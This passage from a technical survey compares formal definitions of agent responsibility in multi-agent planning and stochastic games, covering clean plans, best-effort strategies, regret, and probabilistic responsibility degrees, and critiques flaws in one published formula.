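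Both definitions fail when an outcome has more causes than it needs. In an example from Parker and colleagues, three agents push a car off a cliff when any two would have been enough. Nobody is actively responsible, because one agent's pushing doesn't guarantee that the car goes over, and nobody is passively responsible, because the car would still have gone over if any one agent had stopped. Parker and colleagues therefore add *contributive responsibility*, which they adapt from work by Braham and van Hees. An agent is contributively responsible for φ if φ happened and the agent belongs to some coalition whose actions guaranteed φ, while the actions of the coalition's other members alone did not. Any two of the agents form such a coalition, so all three are contributively responsible for the loss of the car.

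This third form leaves no responsibility gaps of the kind Shi describes. If an avoidable outcome happens, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. To prove this, Parker and colleagues start with the actions of all the agents, which together guarantee φ, and release the agents from their plans one by one. Once all the agents are free, nothing guarantees φ any more, so the guarantee must have ended when one of them was released. That agent is contributively responsible.

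Each form also has an *agentive* variant, which accounts for what the agent knew. For agentive active responsibility, the agent's plan must guarantee φ from every starting state in *Sᵢ*. Suppose an operator has time to pull only one of two levers and doesn't know which one would stop a flood. If she pulls the wrong one, she is actively responsible for the flood, but not agentively, because as far as she knew the lever might have worked. For the passive and contributive forms, Parker and colleagues require only that the agent considered φ possible. Since the agent always considers the true starting state and all the others' plans possible, these agentive variants are the same as the originals.

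### Applying the definitions in advance

An agent *anticipates* a form of responsibility for φ under a plan if there is at least one starting state in *Sᵢ*, and at least one set of plans for the others, with which it would bear that responsibility. Write *H*(*Πᵢ*, *Π₋ᵢ*, *s*) for the history that results when agent *i* follows *Πᵢ*, the others follow *Π₋ᵢ* and the starting state is *s*. Agent *i* anticipates passive responsibility under *Πᵢ* if

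$$\exists s\in S_i\;\exists \Pi_{-i}\;\exists \Pi'_i:\quad H(\Pi_i,\Pi_{-i},s)\models\varphi\ \text{ and }\ H(\Pi'_i,\Pi_{-i},s)\not\models\varphi.$$

The symbol ⊨ means that the history satisfies the formula. An agent anticipates responsibility if it would be responsible in at least one possible case, however unlikely. Parker and colleagues considered requiring responsibility in every possible case but found little use for such a strong notion. A plan is *clean* for φ if the agent does not anticipate passive responsibility for φ under it.

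The car on the cliff is easier to handle before the event than after it. An agent who plans to push must allow for the case in which only one other agent pushes, where its own push decides the outcome. More generally, if an agent anticipates contributive responsibility for φ, some coalition guarantees φ only with the agent's help. If the other members keep to their actions, the agents outside the coalition can act so that φ depends on what the agent does. The agent would then be passively responsible, so it anticipates passive responsibility too. Active responsibility implies contributive responsibility by definition, so a plan with no anticipated passive responsibility also avoids the other two forms.

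Avoiding only agentive active responsibility is much easier, and Parker and colleagues prove that every agent has a plan that does so. Either some history avoids φ, and the agent can follow its own part of that history, or φ is inevitable and nobody is responsible. They suggest that designers could use this result to verify that an artificial agent will never be actively responsible for violating a value, as a step towards provably safe planning. The step is small because a plan passes this test even if avoiding φ depends on another agent that might prevent it.

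If the agent has a plan that guarantees ¬φ, then the clean plans are exactly those that guarantee ¬φ. Any other plan allows φ in some case, and the agent would be passively responsible in that case because it could have prevented φ by switching to a plan that guarantees ¬φ.

### Two vehicles and two steps

In Parker and colleagues' junction example, vehicle 1 does not know whether vehicle 2 has already crossed. Each vehicle can go or wait at each of two steps. They collide if both go at the same step before either has crossed, and after a collision neither can move. If vehicle 2 has already crossed, no plan leads to a collision. If it has not, these are the possible histories. Parker and colleagues discuss two of them, and the rest follow from their rules.

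| | Vehicle 2 goes at step 1 | Vehicle 2 waits, then goes | Vehicle 2 waits twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle 1 goes at step 1** | Collision | Both cross | Only 1 crosses |
| **Vehicle 1 waits, then goes** | Both cross | Collision | Only 1 crosses |
| **Vehicle 1 waits twice** | Only 2 crosses | Only 2 crosses | Neither crosses |

Suppose vehicle 1 plans to go at step 1. It can't be actively responsible for a collision, because vehicle 2 might wait, but it anticipates passive responsibility because of the collision in the first column. It also anticipates passive responsibility if it plans to wait one step, because vehicle 2 might do the same, and then vehicle 1 would have been safe if it had gone at once. Vehicle 1 anticipates no responsibility only if it plans to wait twice.

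Now suppose the bad outcome is that vehicle 1 never crosses. Waiting twice guarantees this outcome from both possible starting states, so that plan brings agentive active responsibility. Each of the other plans fails to get vehicle 1 across in one case where a different plan would have succeeded. Vehicle 1 therefore has no clean plan for this outcome, and waiting twice, the only plan that is clean for collisions, is the worst plan for getting across.

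### Coordinating without talking

Suppose that several agents want to avoid the same outcome φ and cannot communicate. Parker and colleagues' coordination theorem states that if every agent follows a plan that is clean for φ, then φ happens only if it was inevitable. If φ happened although it was avoidable, some agent would be contributively responsible for it. That agent would bear anticipated contributive responsibility, and therefore anticipated passive responsibility, so its plan would not be clean.

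The theorem is most useful when nobody can guarantee success alone. Parker and colleagues describe two agents standing next to separate tables. Each can lift its own table or do nothing, and the goal is to have both tables lifted at the end. If agent 1 lifts and agent 2 does not, the goal fails, but agent 1 could not have prevented that. Lifting is therefore clean for each agent, and doing nothing is not. If both follow clean plans, both tables are lifted. Similarly, at a junction with three or more vehicles, a driver who stays put cannot stop the others from hitting each other, but there is no collision if everybody stays put.

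The theorem assumes that chance plays no part and that every agent knows the rules correctly, considers the actual starting state possible, cares about the same φ and carries out its plan exactly. It also assumes that each agent has found a clean plan, but one may not exist. In matching pennies with a shared goal, for example, a player who picks heads might face a partner who picks tails, in which case tails would have been the better choice. The same problem arises for a player who picks tails. Neither player has a clean plan, so the theorem does not apply.

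### The cost of checking, and the use of planners

Parker and colleagues classify the problems of deciding whether an agent bears each form of responsibility after a known joint plan and whether it anticipates that form under its own plan.

| Form of responsibility | After the event | In advance |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Pᴺᴾ⁽²⁾ | Δ₂ᴾ |
| Agentive active | Δ₂ᴾ | Δ₂ᴾ |
| Passive | NP-complete | NP-complete |
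| Contributive | Σ₂ᴾ | NP-complete |

Pᴺᴾ⁽²⁾ is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with two queries to an NP oracle, and Δ₂ᴾ allows polynomially many queries. Problems in Σ₂ᴾ can be solved by guessing a solution and then checking it in polynomial time using such queries. Entries not marked "complete" are upper bounds.

Contributive responsibility is no harder to check in advance than passive responsibility, because the two coincide when looking ahead. A program can show that a plan is not clean by guessing a starting state, plans for the other agents and a better alternative for the agent, then simulating two histories. Parker and colleagues leave the problem of finding a clean plan for later work. For plans of a given short length, the definition places this problem in Σ₂ᴾ, since a program could guess a plan and then check whether any case makes the agent responsible. Σ₂ᴾ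 is believed, but not proven, to be a harder class than the one that covers checking a given plan.

Parker and colleagues also propose using existing planning software for these checks. Many planners read problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes objects, actions, a starting state and a goal. To test for active responsibility, the planner first searches for any joint plan that avoids φ. If there is one, it searches again with the agent's own actions fixed. If it now finds none, the agent's actions guarantee φ.

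To anticipate passive responsibility, the program makes a second copy of every object, so that the planner works with two copies of the world at once. It requires the other agents to act identically in both copies and the agent to follow its intended plan in the first. The goal is for φ to happen in the first copy but not in the second. If the planner succeeds from any starting state in *Sᵢ*, the plan is not clean. Parker and colleagues give outlines of the code rather than a working system. PDDL also cannot express some LTLf outcomes, because it does not allow one temporal operator inside another.

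### Strategies that react

A strategy can represent a careful driver who waits, looks and then decides, but a fixed plan cannot. For example, vehicle 1 could wait for one step and then go only if vehicle 2 has already crossed. It would never collide and would sometimes get across, whereas it never gets across under the only clean plan.

*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, defines responsibility for strategies. It models a single agent facing an *environment*, which can stand for the weather, other agents or both. At each step the agent moves and the environment responds, and the agent must eventually stop. The user can supply an *environment specification*, a formula that rules out some ways the environment might behave.

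Their definitions correspond to three kinds of strategy that researchers already knew how to compute. A strategy is *winning* for a goal if it achieves the goal against every environment strategy that the specification allows. It is *dominant* if it succeeds against every environment strategy that at least one agent strategy could succeed against. It is *best-effort* if no other strategy does at least as well against all environment strategies and better against some.

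An agent is actively responsible for φ if its strategy is winning for φ and some other strategy might have avoided φ. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks after a plant. If the agent waters the plant in the morning when rain is possible but not certain, it is actively responsible for the plant being watered. If rain is certain, the agent is not actively responsible, because the plant would have been watered anyway.

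They divide passive responsibility into a weak and a strong form. The agent anticipates *weak* passive responsibility for φ if, against some environment strategy, its own strategy results in φ and another would have avoided it. This is the earlier definition with strategies in place of plans, and it applies exactly when the agent's strategy is not dominant for ¬φ. The agent anticipates *strong* passive responsibility if, in addition, the other strategy would have done at least as well at avoiding φ against every environment strategy. This applies exactly when the agent's strategy is not best-effort for ¬φ.

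Suppose the plant must be watered exactly once. An agent that never waters it succeeds if it rains once and fails if it doesn't rain. The agent anticipates weak passive responsibility because watering once would have been better without rain. It does not anticipate strong passive responsibility, because watering once would have been worse with rain. An agent that waters both day and night fails whatever the weather, so the weather does not excuse its failure.

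Dominant strategies rarely exist, so weak passive responsibility is often unavoidable. In the example of the two tables, if the agents have two steps, agent 2 might lift its table at the second step only if agent 1 did nothing at the first. Agent 1 should then have waited. But agent 2 might instead lift only if agent 1 lifts first. So whatever agent 1 does at the first step, there is a possible agent 2 that would have helped if agent 1 had done the opposite. With fixed plans, agent 2 could not respond to what agent 1 did, so agent 1 could avoid weak passive responsibility by lifting at once. This would work again if the specification ruled out an agent 2 that lifts only when agent 1 waits.

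Best-effort strategies always exist, and where a dominant strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the dominant ones. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent always choose a best-effort strategy. This advice seems sound for a single agent, but the coordination theorem doesn't extend to it. In matching pennies, heads and tails are both best-effort, so two players who want to match can each avoid strong passive responsibility and still fail to match.

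### Algorithms for strategies

De Giacomo and colleagues' algorithms translate formulas into *automata*, simple machines that read a history step by step and accept or reject it. To check whether a strategy is winning for φ, an algorithm builds one automaton that accepts histories in which φ fails, another for histories that the environment specification allows, and a third for histories that the strategy can produce. It then combines the three into a single automaton that accepts only the histories they all accept. If this automaton accepts no histories, the strategy is winning. A similar search without the third automaton checks whether φ is avoidable at all. Together, the two checks determine whether the strategy brings active responsibility for φ.

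For weak passive responsibility, the algorithm looks for a pair of histories, one in which the agent follows its strategy and φ happens, and another in which the agent does something else and φ does not happen. Another automaton ensures that one environment strategy could have produced both histories. It requires the environment to respond identically as long as the agent's moves are the same, but allows different responses after they diverge. The PDDL version similarly uses two copies of the world, but requires the others' actions to stay the same to the end.

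For strong passive responsibility, the algorithm treats the problem as a game and sorts its positions into winning, pending and losing. The agent can guarantee ¬φ from a winning position, but it can avoid φ from a pending one only if the environment responds suitably. The strategy is best-effort if it guarantees ¬φ from every winning position it can reach and keeps ¬φ possible from every pending one.

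The costs depend on which part of the input grows.

| Problem | Size of the outcome formula | Size of the environment specification | Size of the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active responsibility | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |
| Weak passive, anticipated or attributed | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |
| Strong passive, anticipated or attributed | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |

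PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time, on the scale of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion for *n* = 5 and 18 billion billion for *n* = 6. To attribute passive responsibility after a known history, the algorithms add the environment's observed responses to the specification and run the same checks. The computation required is polynomial in the length of the history.

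These are worst-case bounds, and outcome formulas are often short. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) notes that constructing a winning strategy for an LTLf goal is also 2EXPTIME-complete, yet the best-known programs for it scale well in practice. This is encouraging, but it concerns a related problem. De Giacomo and colleagues prove their bounds but do not time an implementation.

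### Several values at once

An agent usually must consider more than one outcome. In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) imagine a robot called Anna that cleans a shopping centre. She has to water the plants, empty the bins, clean the windows, collect litter and sweep the floor, and a customer called Ben may get in her way. In general, the values are ranked in levels. To compare two histories, Anna takes the number of values satisfied minus the number violated at the top level, and looks at the next level only if there is a tie.

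It would be simple to hold Anna responsible for every value that she could have satisfied and didn't. But suppose she did nothing, when she had time either to water the plants or to empty the bins. She would be responsible for both failures, exactly as if she had had time for both jobs. Parker and colleagues therefore always compare her with one alternative strategy at a time. If *H* is what happened and *H′* is what would have happened under the alternative, she is passively responsible for the set

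$$\mathrm{Sat}(H)\setminus\mathrm{Sat}(H'),$$

where Sat(*H*) lists the values that *H* satisfies and the negations of those it violates. If she watered the plants when she could have emptied the bins instead, the set is "plants watered, bins not emptied", which records the gain along with the loss.

Her *anticipated* responsibility under a strategy is the worst such set over everything Ben might do and every alternative open to her. This definition is pessimistic. The alternatives include the strategy she is already following, and comparing it with itself gives the empty set, so the worst set can never be better than empty. The good a strategy would do in most cases cannot offset its worst case.

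Decision theorists have long used a similar quantity called *regret*, the difference between the result of a choice and the best result that was available given what everyone else did. A *regret-minimising* strategy makes the worst possible regret as small as possible. Parker and colleagues prove that the strategies that minimise anticipated passive responsibility are exactly the regret-minimising ones. They define the regret from *H* to *H′* as Sat(*H*) ∖ Sat(*H′*), and the anticipated regret of a strategy as the worst such set over all behaviour by others and all alternatives. Anticipated passive responsibility is the same set, chosen from the same collection by the same ranking.

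The proof is short because the definition of responsibility already contains the comparison used to calculate regret. But it shows that minimising responsibility here amounts to minimising regret, and so has the same known weaknesses. Suppose one strategy lets Anna finish four jobs if Ben stays out of her way but only one if he blocks her, while another lets her finish three in either case. If the jobs are equally important, the first strategy has a worst-case regret of two jobs and the second has a worst-case regret of one. To minimise her responsibility, Anna should pick the second, even if Ben blocks her only one day in a hundred and the first would complete 3.97 jobs a day on average.

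Anna might object that she had a good reason for taking the risk. In Parker and colleagues' terms, she has a *weak excuse* against an alternative if Ben might have done something that would have made her own strategy the better one. If she is responsible for a set only when she has no weak excuse, the strategies that minimise her anticipated responsibility are exactly those that no other strategy dominates. This is very close to De Giacomo and colleagues' strong passive responsibility. In the example, both of Anna's strategies are undominated.

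A stricter rule would accept an excuse only if her strategy could have won by at least as much as it lost. That rule can create a cycle. If three strategies each yield 3, 2 and 0 jobs, but in different orders, every strategy can lose to another by a larger margin than it can win by. Parker and colleagues therefore keep the weak version. They recommend minimising responsibility both with and without excuses. This is always possible because any strategy that dominates a regret-minimising one is itself regret-minimising.

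### Trying the rules out

Researchers had compared plans by anticipated responsibility before these results. In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, Grandi, Lorini and Parker compared two responsibility criteria with an optimistic rule, which takes risks, and a pessimistic rule, which avoids them. Parker then reported an experiment in a 2023 workshop paper, *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection*.

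Some natural rules for selecting a plan are flawed. One rule adds up every violation the agent might be responsible for across all possible cases and selects the plan with the least bad total. A plan that always violates exactly one of three values, but not always the same one, then counts as violating all three. It loses to a plan that always violates the two most important values, even though the first plan gives a better result in every case. Judging each plan by its worst single case, as regret does, avoids this problem. Parker's regret rules can still select a plan that is worse in every case if the ranking of two values depends on whether a third holds. The counting method in the 2024 paper excludes such rankings.

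In the experiment, two agents each made a single choice among four actions, and a random draw decided which of four values each pair of actions would satisfy. In the first version, both agents gave the values weights of 40, 10, 0 and −50. In the third, one agent used weights of 10, 40, 0 and −50 and the other used 10, 0, 40 and −50. An optimistic agent chose the action with the best possible result, and a pessimistic agent chose the action whose worst possible result was least bad. There were two types of regret-minimising agent. The simpler type added up violations that it could have avoided separately, and the "consistent" type counted only those it could have avoided together. Parker ran each pairing 100,000 times. The table gives the first agent's average score.

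| First agent's rule | Shared values, optimistic partner | Shared values, random partner | Conflicting values, optimistic partner | Conflicting values, random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 33.2 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Pessimistic | 21.4 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 12.3 |
| Regret-minimising | 24.2 | 13.1 | 18.2 | 13.3 |
| Consistent regret-minimising | 29.4 | 13.7 | 20.1 | 13.7 |
| Random | 9.2 | −0.1 | 5.5 | 0.0 |

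Optimism does best when both agents want the same thing and both are optimists, because they aim for the same good result. A planner that could choose both actions still did better, averaging 48.5. If each value is equally likely to hold or not, about two of the sixteen pairs of actions get the top score of 50, so two optimists can easily aim at different pairs. Consistent regret minimisation does best with a random partner in every version.

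Parker concludes that optimism did best with every non-random partner in the first two versions. But in his figures for the second, in which the agents disagreed slightly, consistent regret minimisation scored 26.4 with an optimistic partner and optimism scored 24. He calls the experiment preliminary, and it is a weak test of anticipation because there were only two agents, they acted once, and the worlds were random, so no plan had a structure that an agent could exploit by looking ahead.

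### What a clean plan guarantees

If an agent follows a clean plan and φ happens anyway, then the agent could not have prevented it, given what the others did. This guarantee covers only the agent's contribution, so φ may still happen in every run. For example, at a junction with several vehicles, a driver who never moves has a clean plan even if the others crash in front of her. Only the coordination theorem derives a guarantee about φ itself from clean plans, and it requires every agent to take part.

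The guarantee also covers only the *k* steps of the run. A plan that leaves a vehicle stopped on a railway line at the last step is clean with respect to avoiding a collision within *k* steps, even if a train is due at step *k* + 1. A larger *k* would cover this train but not later ones. A better approach is to include the danger in the definition of the bad outcome, for instance by counting any run that ends on the line as bad, though this works only for dangers the designer has thought of.

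If every plan may bring responsibility, the agent can use a best-effort strategy or minimise regret. It can also secure as much as possible without comparing the result with what other choices would have achieved. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) gives each objective a weight and constructs strategies that maximise the total weight achieved, using the environment's behaviour as the agent observes it. An agent that follows such a strategy may be open to blame for an objective it gave up, but the strategy shows which objectives the agent could secure.

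All of these methods are limited by their lack of probabilities. Parker and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that it would be more natural to hold an agent responsible for allowing an outcome only if the outcome was reasonably likely, which their model cannot express. As a result, a one-in-a-million possibility can count against a plan as much as an even chance. Choices with very different risks can also look the same. Suppose a vehicle on ice can use either of two braking systems, which fail independently with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. Either might fail when the other would have worked, so neither choice is clean, both are best-effort, and both have the same worst regret. These definitions therefore give the vehicle no reason to use the more reliable brakes.

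## Active and passive responsibility as ratios in stochastic games

*Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) adds probabilities to Parker and colleagues' account of active and passive responsibility. An agent is actively responsible for an outcome it guarantees and passively responsible for one it does not avoid. The paper gives each kind of responsibility a degree between 0 and 1, which an agent can weigh against its reward.

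### A game with unknown probabilities

The model is a stochastic game in which agents see the current state and follow memoryless strategies that may be random. Mu and colleagues treat the probability that an agent takes a given action in a given state as a variable, so the transition probabilities are polynomials in these variables, as in a parametric Markov chain. A choice of values is *admissible* if every probability lies between 0 and 1 and each agent's action probabilities in each state sum to 1. Every admissible choice corresponds to a strategy profile.

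In the running example, someone repeatedly throws a ball to two agents. On each throw, each agent either tries to catch the ball or skips. If both try, they collide, and if both skip, the ball drops. Agent 1 skips with probability *x*₁ and agent 2 with probability *x*₂, regardless of what happened on earlier throws.

| | Agent 2 tries to catch | Agent 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 tries to catch** | Collision: (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂) | Agent 1 scores: (1 − *x*₁)*x*₂ |
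| **Agent 1 skips** | Agent 2 scores: *x*₁(1 − *x*₂) | Drop: *x*₁*x*₂ |

The two actions together settle the result of a throw, so all the randomness in this game comes from the agents' own choices.

### The two ratios

Both degrees refer to a joint plan π, which lists an action for each agent at each step. Agent *i*'s active degree for an outcome φ is

$$\frac{P(\varphi\text{ occurs and agent } i \text{ acts as in }\pi)}{P(\varphi\text{ occurs})}$$

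if φ is avoidable, and 0 otherwise. Its passive degree is

$$\frac{P(\varphi\text{ does not occur and everyone except } i \text{ acts as in }\pi)}{P(\varphi\text{ does not occur})}$$

if φ is achievable, and 0 otherwise.

Mu and colleagues illustrate the active degree with a plan in which both agents skip and the outcome that agent 1 fails to catch the next ball. Agent 1 guarantees this outcome by skipping, so it is actively responsible. The outcome occurs exactly when agent 1 skips, so the numerator and denominator are both *x*₁, and the active degree is 1.

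For the passive degree, the outcome is a collision on the next throw, the plan is that both agents try to catch, and each skips with probability *x*. Agent 1 could avoid the collision by skipping while agent 2 still tries to catch, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*). The probability of no collision is 1 − (1 − *x*)² = *x*(2 − *x*). The passive degree is therefore

$$\frac{x(1-x)}{x(2-x)}=\frac{1-x}{2-x}.$$

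Mu and colleagues give a different result, *x*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *x* + *x*²), in both the 2025 conference paper and a preprint with the same title (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2024). Their denominator is the sum of *x*², *x*(1 − *x*) and (1 − *x*)². This sum wrongly includes the probability of a collision and omits one of the two cases in which a single agent catches the ball, so the formula doesn't follow from their definition.

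| Probability of skipping, *x* | Probability of a collision | Passive degree from the definition | Passive degree as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.474 | 0.099 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.497 | 0.010 |

The two formulas agree at *x* = ½, where the errors cancel. As *x* falls towards 0 and a collision becomes almost certain, the printed value goes to 0 while the correct one rises towards ½. The calculations below use the correct formula.

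### The logic PATL+R

Mu and colleagues' logic, PATL+R, adds reward and responsibility to the formulas about coalitions and probabilities. The formula

$$\langle\{1,2\}\rangle D_{\le 0.4}[\mathrm{CPR}_{1,\pi}(\Diamond_{\le k}\,\text{collision})]$$

states that agent 1's passive degree for a collision within *k* steps is at most 0.4. CPR stands for causal passive responsibility, and CAR is the active counterpart.

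In formulas about probability and reward, ⟨{1,2}⟩ means "agents 1 and 2 have a strategy such that", but the formal definition of the responsibility operator evaluates the degree for a given plan and includes no choice of strategy. To find out whether a coalition can keep a degree within some limit, we therefore have to search for admissible values of the variables that do so. For a collision on the next throw, with both agents skipping equally often, the passive degree is at most 0.4 exactly when *x* is at least ⅓.

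The definition also does not specify what agents outside the coalition do, even in formulas about probability, whereas in Mu and Najib's later logic the coalition must succeed whatever those agents do.

To calculate an active degree, a program first lists the histories in which φ occurs. It then keeps agent *i* to its plan, varies what the others do, and lists the histories in which φ still occurs. If at least one history avoids φ, the program divides the probability of the second list by that of the first. Otherwise it returns 0. For a passive degree, it keeps the other agents to the plan, varies agent *i*'s actions, and uses histories in which φ does not occur. If the program leaves the variables in place, it returns a formula that we can evaluate for any strategies.

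Mu and colleagues prove that checking a PATL+R formula is in PSPACE, which is also the known bound for the corresponding logic without responsibility. They argue that each plan and each history takes up only polynomial space. However, the printed algorithms store whole sets of histories, which can be exponentially large. The ball game has 4ᵏ possible sequences of joint actions, over a million for ten throws and over a trillion for twenty. With numerical probabilities, a program can save memory by adding each history's probability to a running total and discarding the history, but it still has to go through every history. The PSPACE argument also assumes that *k* is not much larger than the model.

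### Why a capped ratio need not cap the probability of harm

Suppose both agents must keep their passive degree for a collision below ½. If each skips with probability *x*, that degree is (1 − *x*)/(2 − *x*), which is below ½ for every *x* above 0. They therefore meet the cap even when they collide on 98 throws in 100. The degree is undefined only at *x* = 0, where a collision is certain and the ratio is 0/0, so it is unclear whether that strategy meets the cap.

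The cap has so little effect because the passive degree is the conditional probability that agent 1 alone skipped, given that there was no collision. When both agents nearly always try to catch, throws without a collision are rare, and in almost all of them exactly one agent skipped, with agent 1 and agent 2 equally likely to be the one. The passive degree depends on how these throws divide between the agents, not on how common they are.

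A lower cap works better in this game, provided that both agents obey it. Write *a* and *b* for the passive degrees of agents 1 and 2, which may now skip at different rates. Mu and colleagues do not derive the following relation, but it follows from the probabilities of the four results:

$$P(\text{collision})=\frac{ab}{(1-a)(1-b)}.$$

If neither degree exceeds some *d* below ½, the probability of a collision is at most (*d*/(1 − *d*))². This bound is about 0.44 for *d* = 0.4 and about 0.012 for *d* = 0.1.

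If only agent 1 obeys the cap, even a very low cap does not usefully limit collisions, for example when agent 2 skips one throw in ten.

| Agent 1's strategy | Probability of a collision | Agent 1's passive degree |
|---|---|---|
| Skips 99 throws in 100 | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| Skips 1 throw in 100 | 0.891 | 0.08 |

A cap of 0.1 rules out the careful strategy and allows the reckless one. In general, agent 1 lowers its passive degree by trying to catch more often, because it is then less likely to be the one whose skipping prevented a collision. The cap therefore encourages more frequent attempts, when a limit on responsibility should encourage fewer.

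The active degree, by contrast, is too strict. In the example where agent 1 fails to catch the ball, its active degree is 1 whether it skips every throw or one in a thousand. A cap below 1 would therefore exclude every strategy under which the outcome could happen. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the agent's plan guarantees the outcome. A collision happens only if both agents try to catch, so an agent that plans to catch has an active degree of 1 for a collision, even though the other agent could have prevented it by skipping.

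The ratios also do not help the vehicle on ice choose between its two braking systems, because using the more reliable brakes does not lower its responsibility. If the vehicle always uses the brakes it plans to use, the algorithms return an active degree of 1, because every crash happens while it is following its plan. They also return a passive degree of 1, because there are no other agents to keep to a plan. The formal definition instead gives 0 for both degrees, because it counts an outcome as avoidable only if some plan certainly avoids it, and as achievable only if some plan certainly produces it. This disagreement between the algorithms and the definition does not arise in the ball game, where chance plays no part once the agents have acted.

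Mu and Najib later moved to Shapley shares, on the grounds that the earlier approach did not use counterfactual reasoning or guarantee fair attribution.

### Reward, responsibility and equilibrium

Mu and colleagues combine the two degrees into a single responsibility value by adding the active degree to the passive degree weighted by θ. An agent's utility depends on this value and on its expected reward. In the simplest version, utility is λ₁ times the expected reward minus λ₂ times the responsibility value. They suggest that different utility functions could represent different norms, with the responsibility term acting as a sanction.

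The procedure finds the strategy profiles that satisfy a given formula, then searches among them for a *Nash equilibrium*, a strategy profile in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. If an agent randomises at equilibrium, all the actions it uses should give it the same utility, since otherwise it would drop the worse ones. This condition gives one or more equations for each agent that randomises. Solving them is in PSPACE, by a known result about deciding whether systems of polynomial equations and inequalities have real solutions.

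The theorem behind this method assumes that an agent's utility is monotonic in its own action probabilities, meaning that utility never rises and then falls, or the reverse, as a probability increases. The ratios can violate this assumption. In the ball game, agent 1 earns 2 for trying to catch and 1 for skipping, while agent 2 earns 1 for trying and 2 for skipping. Suppose there is one throw, agent 1 skips with probability 0.1, and agent 2 subtracts from its reward 10/9 times its degree of passive responsibility for a collision.

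| Agent 2's strategy | Reward | Passive degree | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tries to catch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Skips half the time | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Always skips | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |

Mu and colleagues do not consider this case. Both actions give agent 2 the same utility, so the equations allow it to randomise, but any mixture of the two is worse than either alone. A program that relied on the equations could therefore report a false equilibrium.

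The paper's numerical equilibria, both of which concern a collision or a drop within two throws, also have problems. In the example that considers only reward, Mu and colleagues report that agent 1 skips with probability 0.78 and agent 2 with probability ⅔. These values do not satisfy their printed equations. The first equation requires *x*₂ to be about 0.78, and the second then requires *x*₁ to be about 1.31, which is not a probability. The payoff in this example also includes only histories that end in a collision or a drop, so two agents who never fail earn nothing. If every throw counted, agent 1 would always try to catch and agent 2 would always skip, because each would earn more that way whatever the other did. There would then be no failures.

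The example that considers only active responsibility does arrive at this arrangement, with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1. The plan here is that agent 1 catches and then skips, while agent 2 skips twice. The probability of a failure within two throws is

$$1-(x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2)^2,$$

which is 0 at the reported equilibrium, so both active degrees are 0/0. We could define 0/0 as 0, but the degrees would then jump when an agent made the slightest mistake. If agent 1 skipped one throw in a thousand and agent 2 still always skipped, the probability of a failure would be about 0.002. Agent 1's active degree would be just under ½, and agent 2's would be 1.

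### Horizons, memory and hidden information

Every outcome in PATL+R has a time limit, so a formula can describe a collision within a thousand throws but not one that could happen at any time in an endless run.

Probabilities are less informative when there is no limit on the length of a run. *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) compares an agent that must reach a certain state at every step with one that must reach it at least once in every hundred steps. Each has an even chance of reaching it at any step. In an endless run, both eventually fail with probability 1, although the second task is far easier. Mu and Oren therefore propose a measure based on *entropy*, here the rate at which the number of successful histories grows with their length. The harder task scores 0.5 and the easier one almost 1.

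Over any realistic run, however, probabilities distinguish the two tasks clearly. Over a thousand steps, the chance of success is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for the harder task and almost exactly 1 for the easier one. Entropy also counts histories without weighting them by probability, so an unlikely way to succeed counts as much as a likely one. Mu and Oren compared their measures on a repeated prisoner's dilemma of up to 20 steps, in which each agent defected with probability 0.25. The measures gave different values, so the choice between them matters, but the experiment does not show which is best.

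Memoryless strategies are a serious restriction even with a time limit. A driver who has ten steps to cross a junction might wait for a large gap at first and accept a smaller one as the deadline approaches. A memoryless strategy can allow this only if the state includes the time remaining, which could multiply the number of states by ten. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes with time limits often call for strategies with finite memory, and Mu and Najib add that their parametric model would not be enough for these. In *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), Mu and Oren let strategies depend on the whole history, but they return to memoryless ones in their 2026 paper.

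Mu and colleagues also assume perfect information, whereas Parker and colleagues' agents may be unsure of the starting state. If agents had both imperfect information and unlimited memory, the checking problem would be *undecidable*, meaning that no program could give the right answer in every case. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this is true even for PATL, the logic that PATL+R extends, and instead studies strategies with a fixed limit on memory. An agent with such a strategy could track a responsibility budget only by rounding its running total to one of a fixed number of values.

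## Shares of avoidable probability and the equilibria they produce

Under the ratios of Mu and colleagues, two agents can stay within a cap on their responsibility while colliding on nearly every throw. Mu and Najib's later measure avoids this by dividing up the part of the outcome's probability that the agents could have avoided.

### From a coalition's value to an agent's share

Fix a strategy profile σ and an outcome φ. The value of a coalition *C* is the probability of φ when the members of *C* keep to their strategies and everyone else switches to whatever strategies make φ least likely:

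$$v(C)=\min_{\sigma'_{-C}}P(\varphi\text{ under }\sigma_C\text{ and }\sigma'_{-C})$$

If *C* contains every agent, nobody is left to switch, and *v*(*N*) is the probability of φ under the chosen strategies. If *C* is empty, everyone switches, and *v*(∅) is the lowest probability the agents could achieve together. The difference, *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), is the avoidable probability, and an agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley share of that difference.

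Suppose neither vehicle brakes at the icy junction.

| Who keeps driving | Who switches to braking | Probability of a crash |
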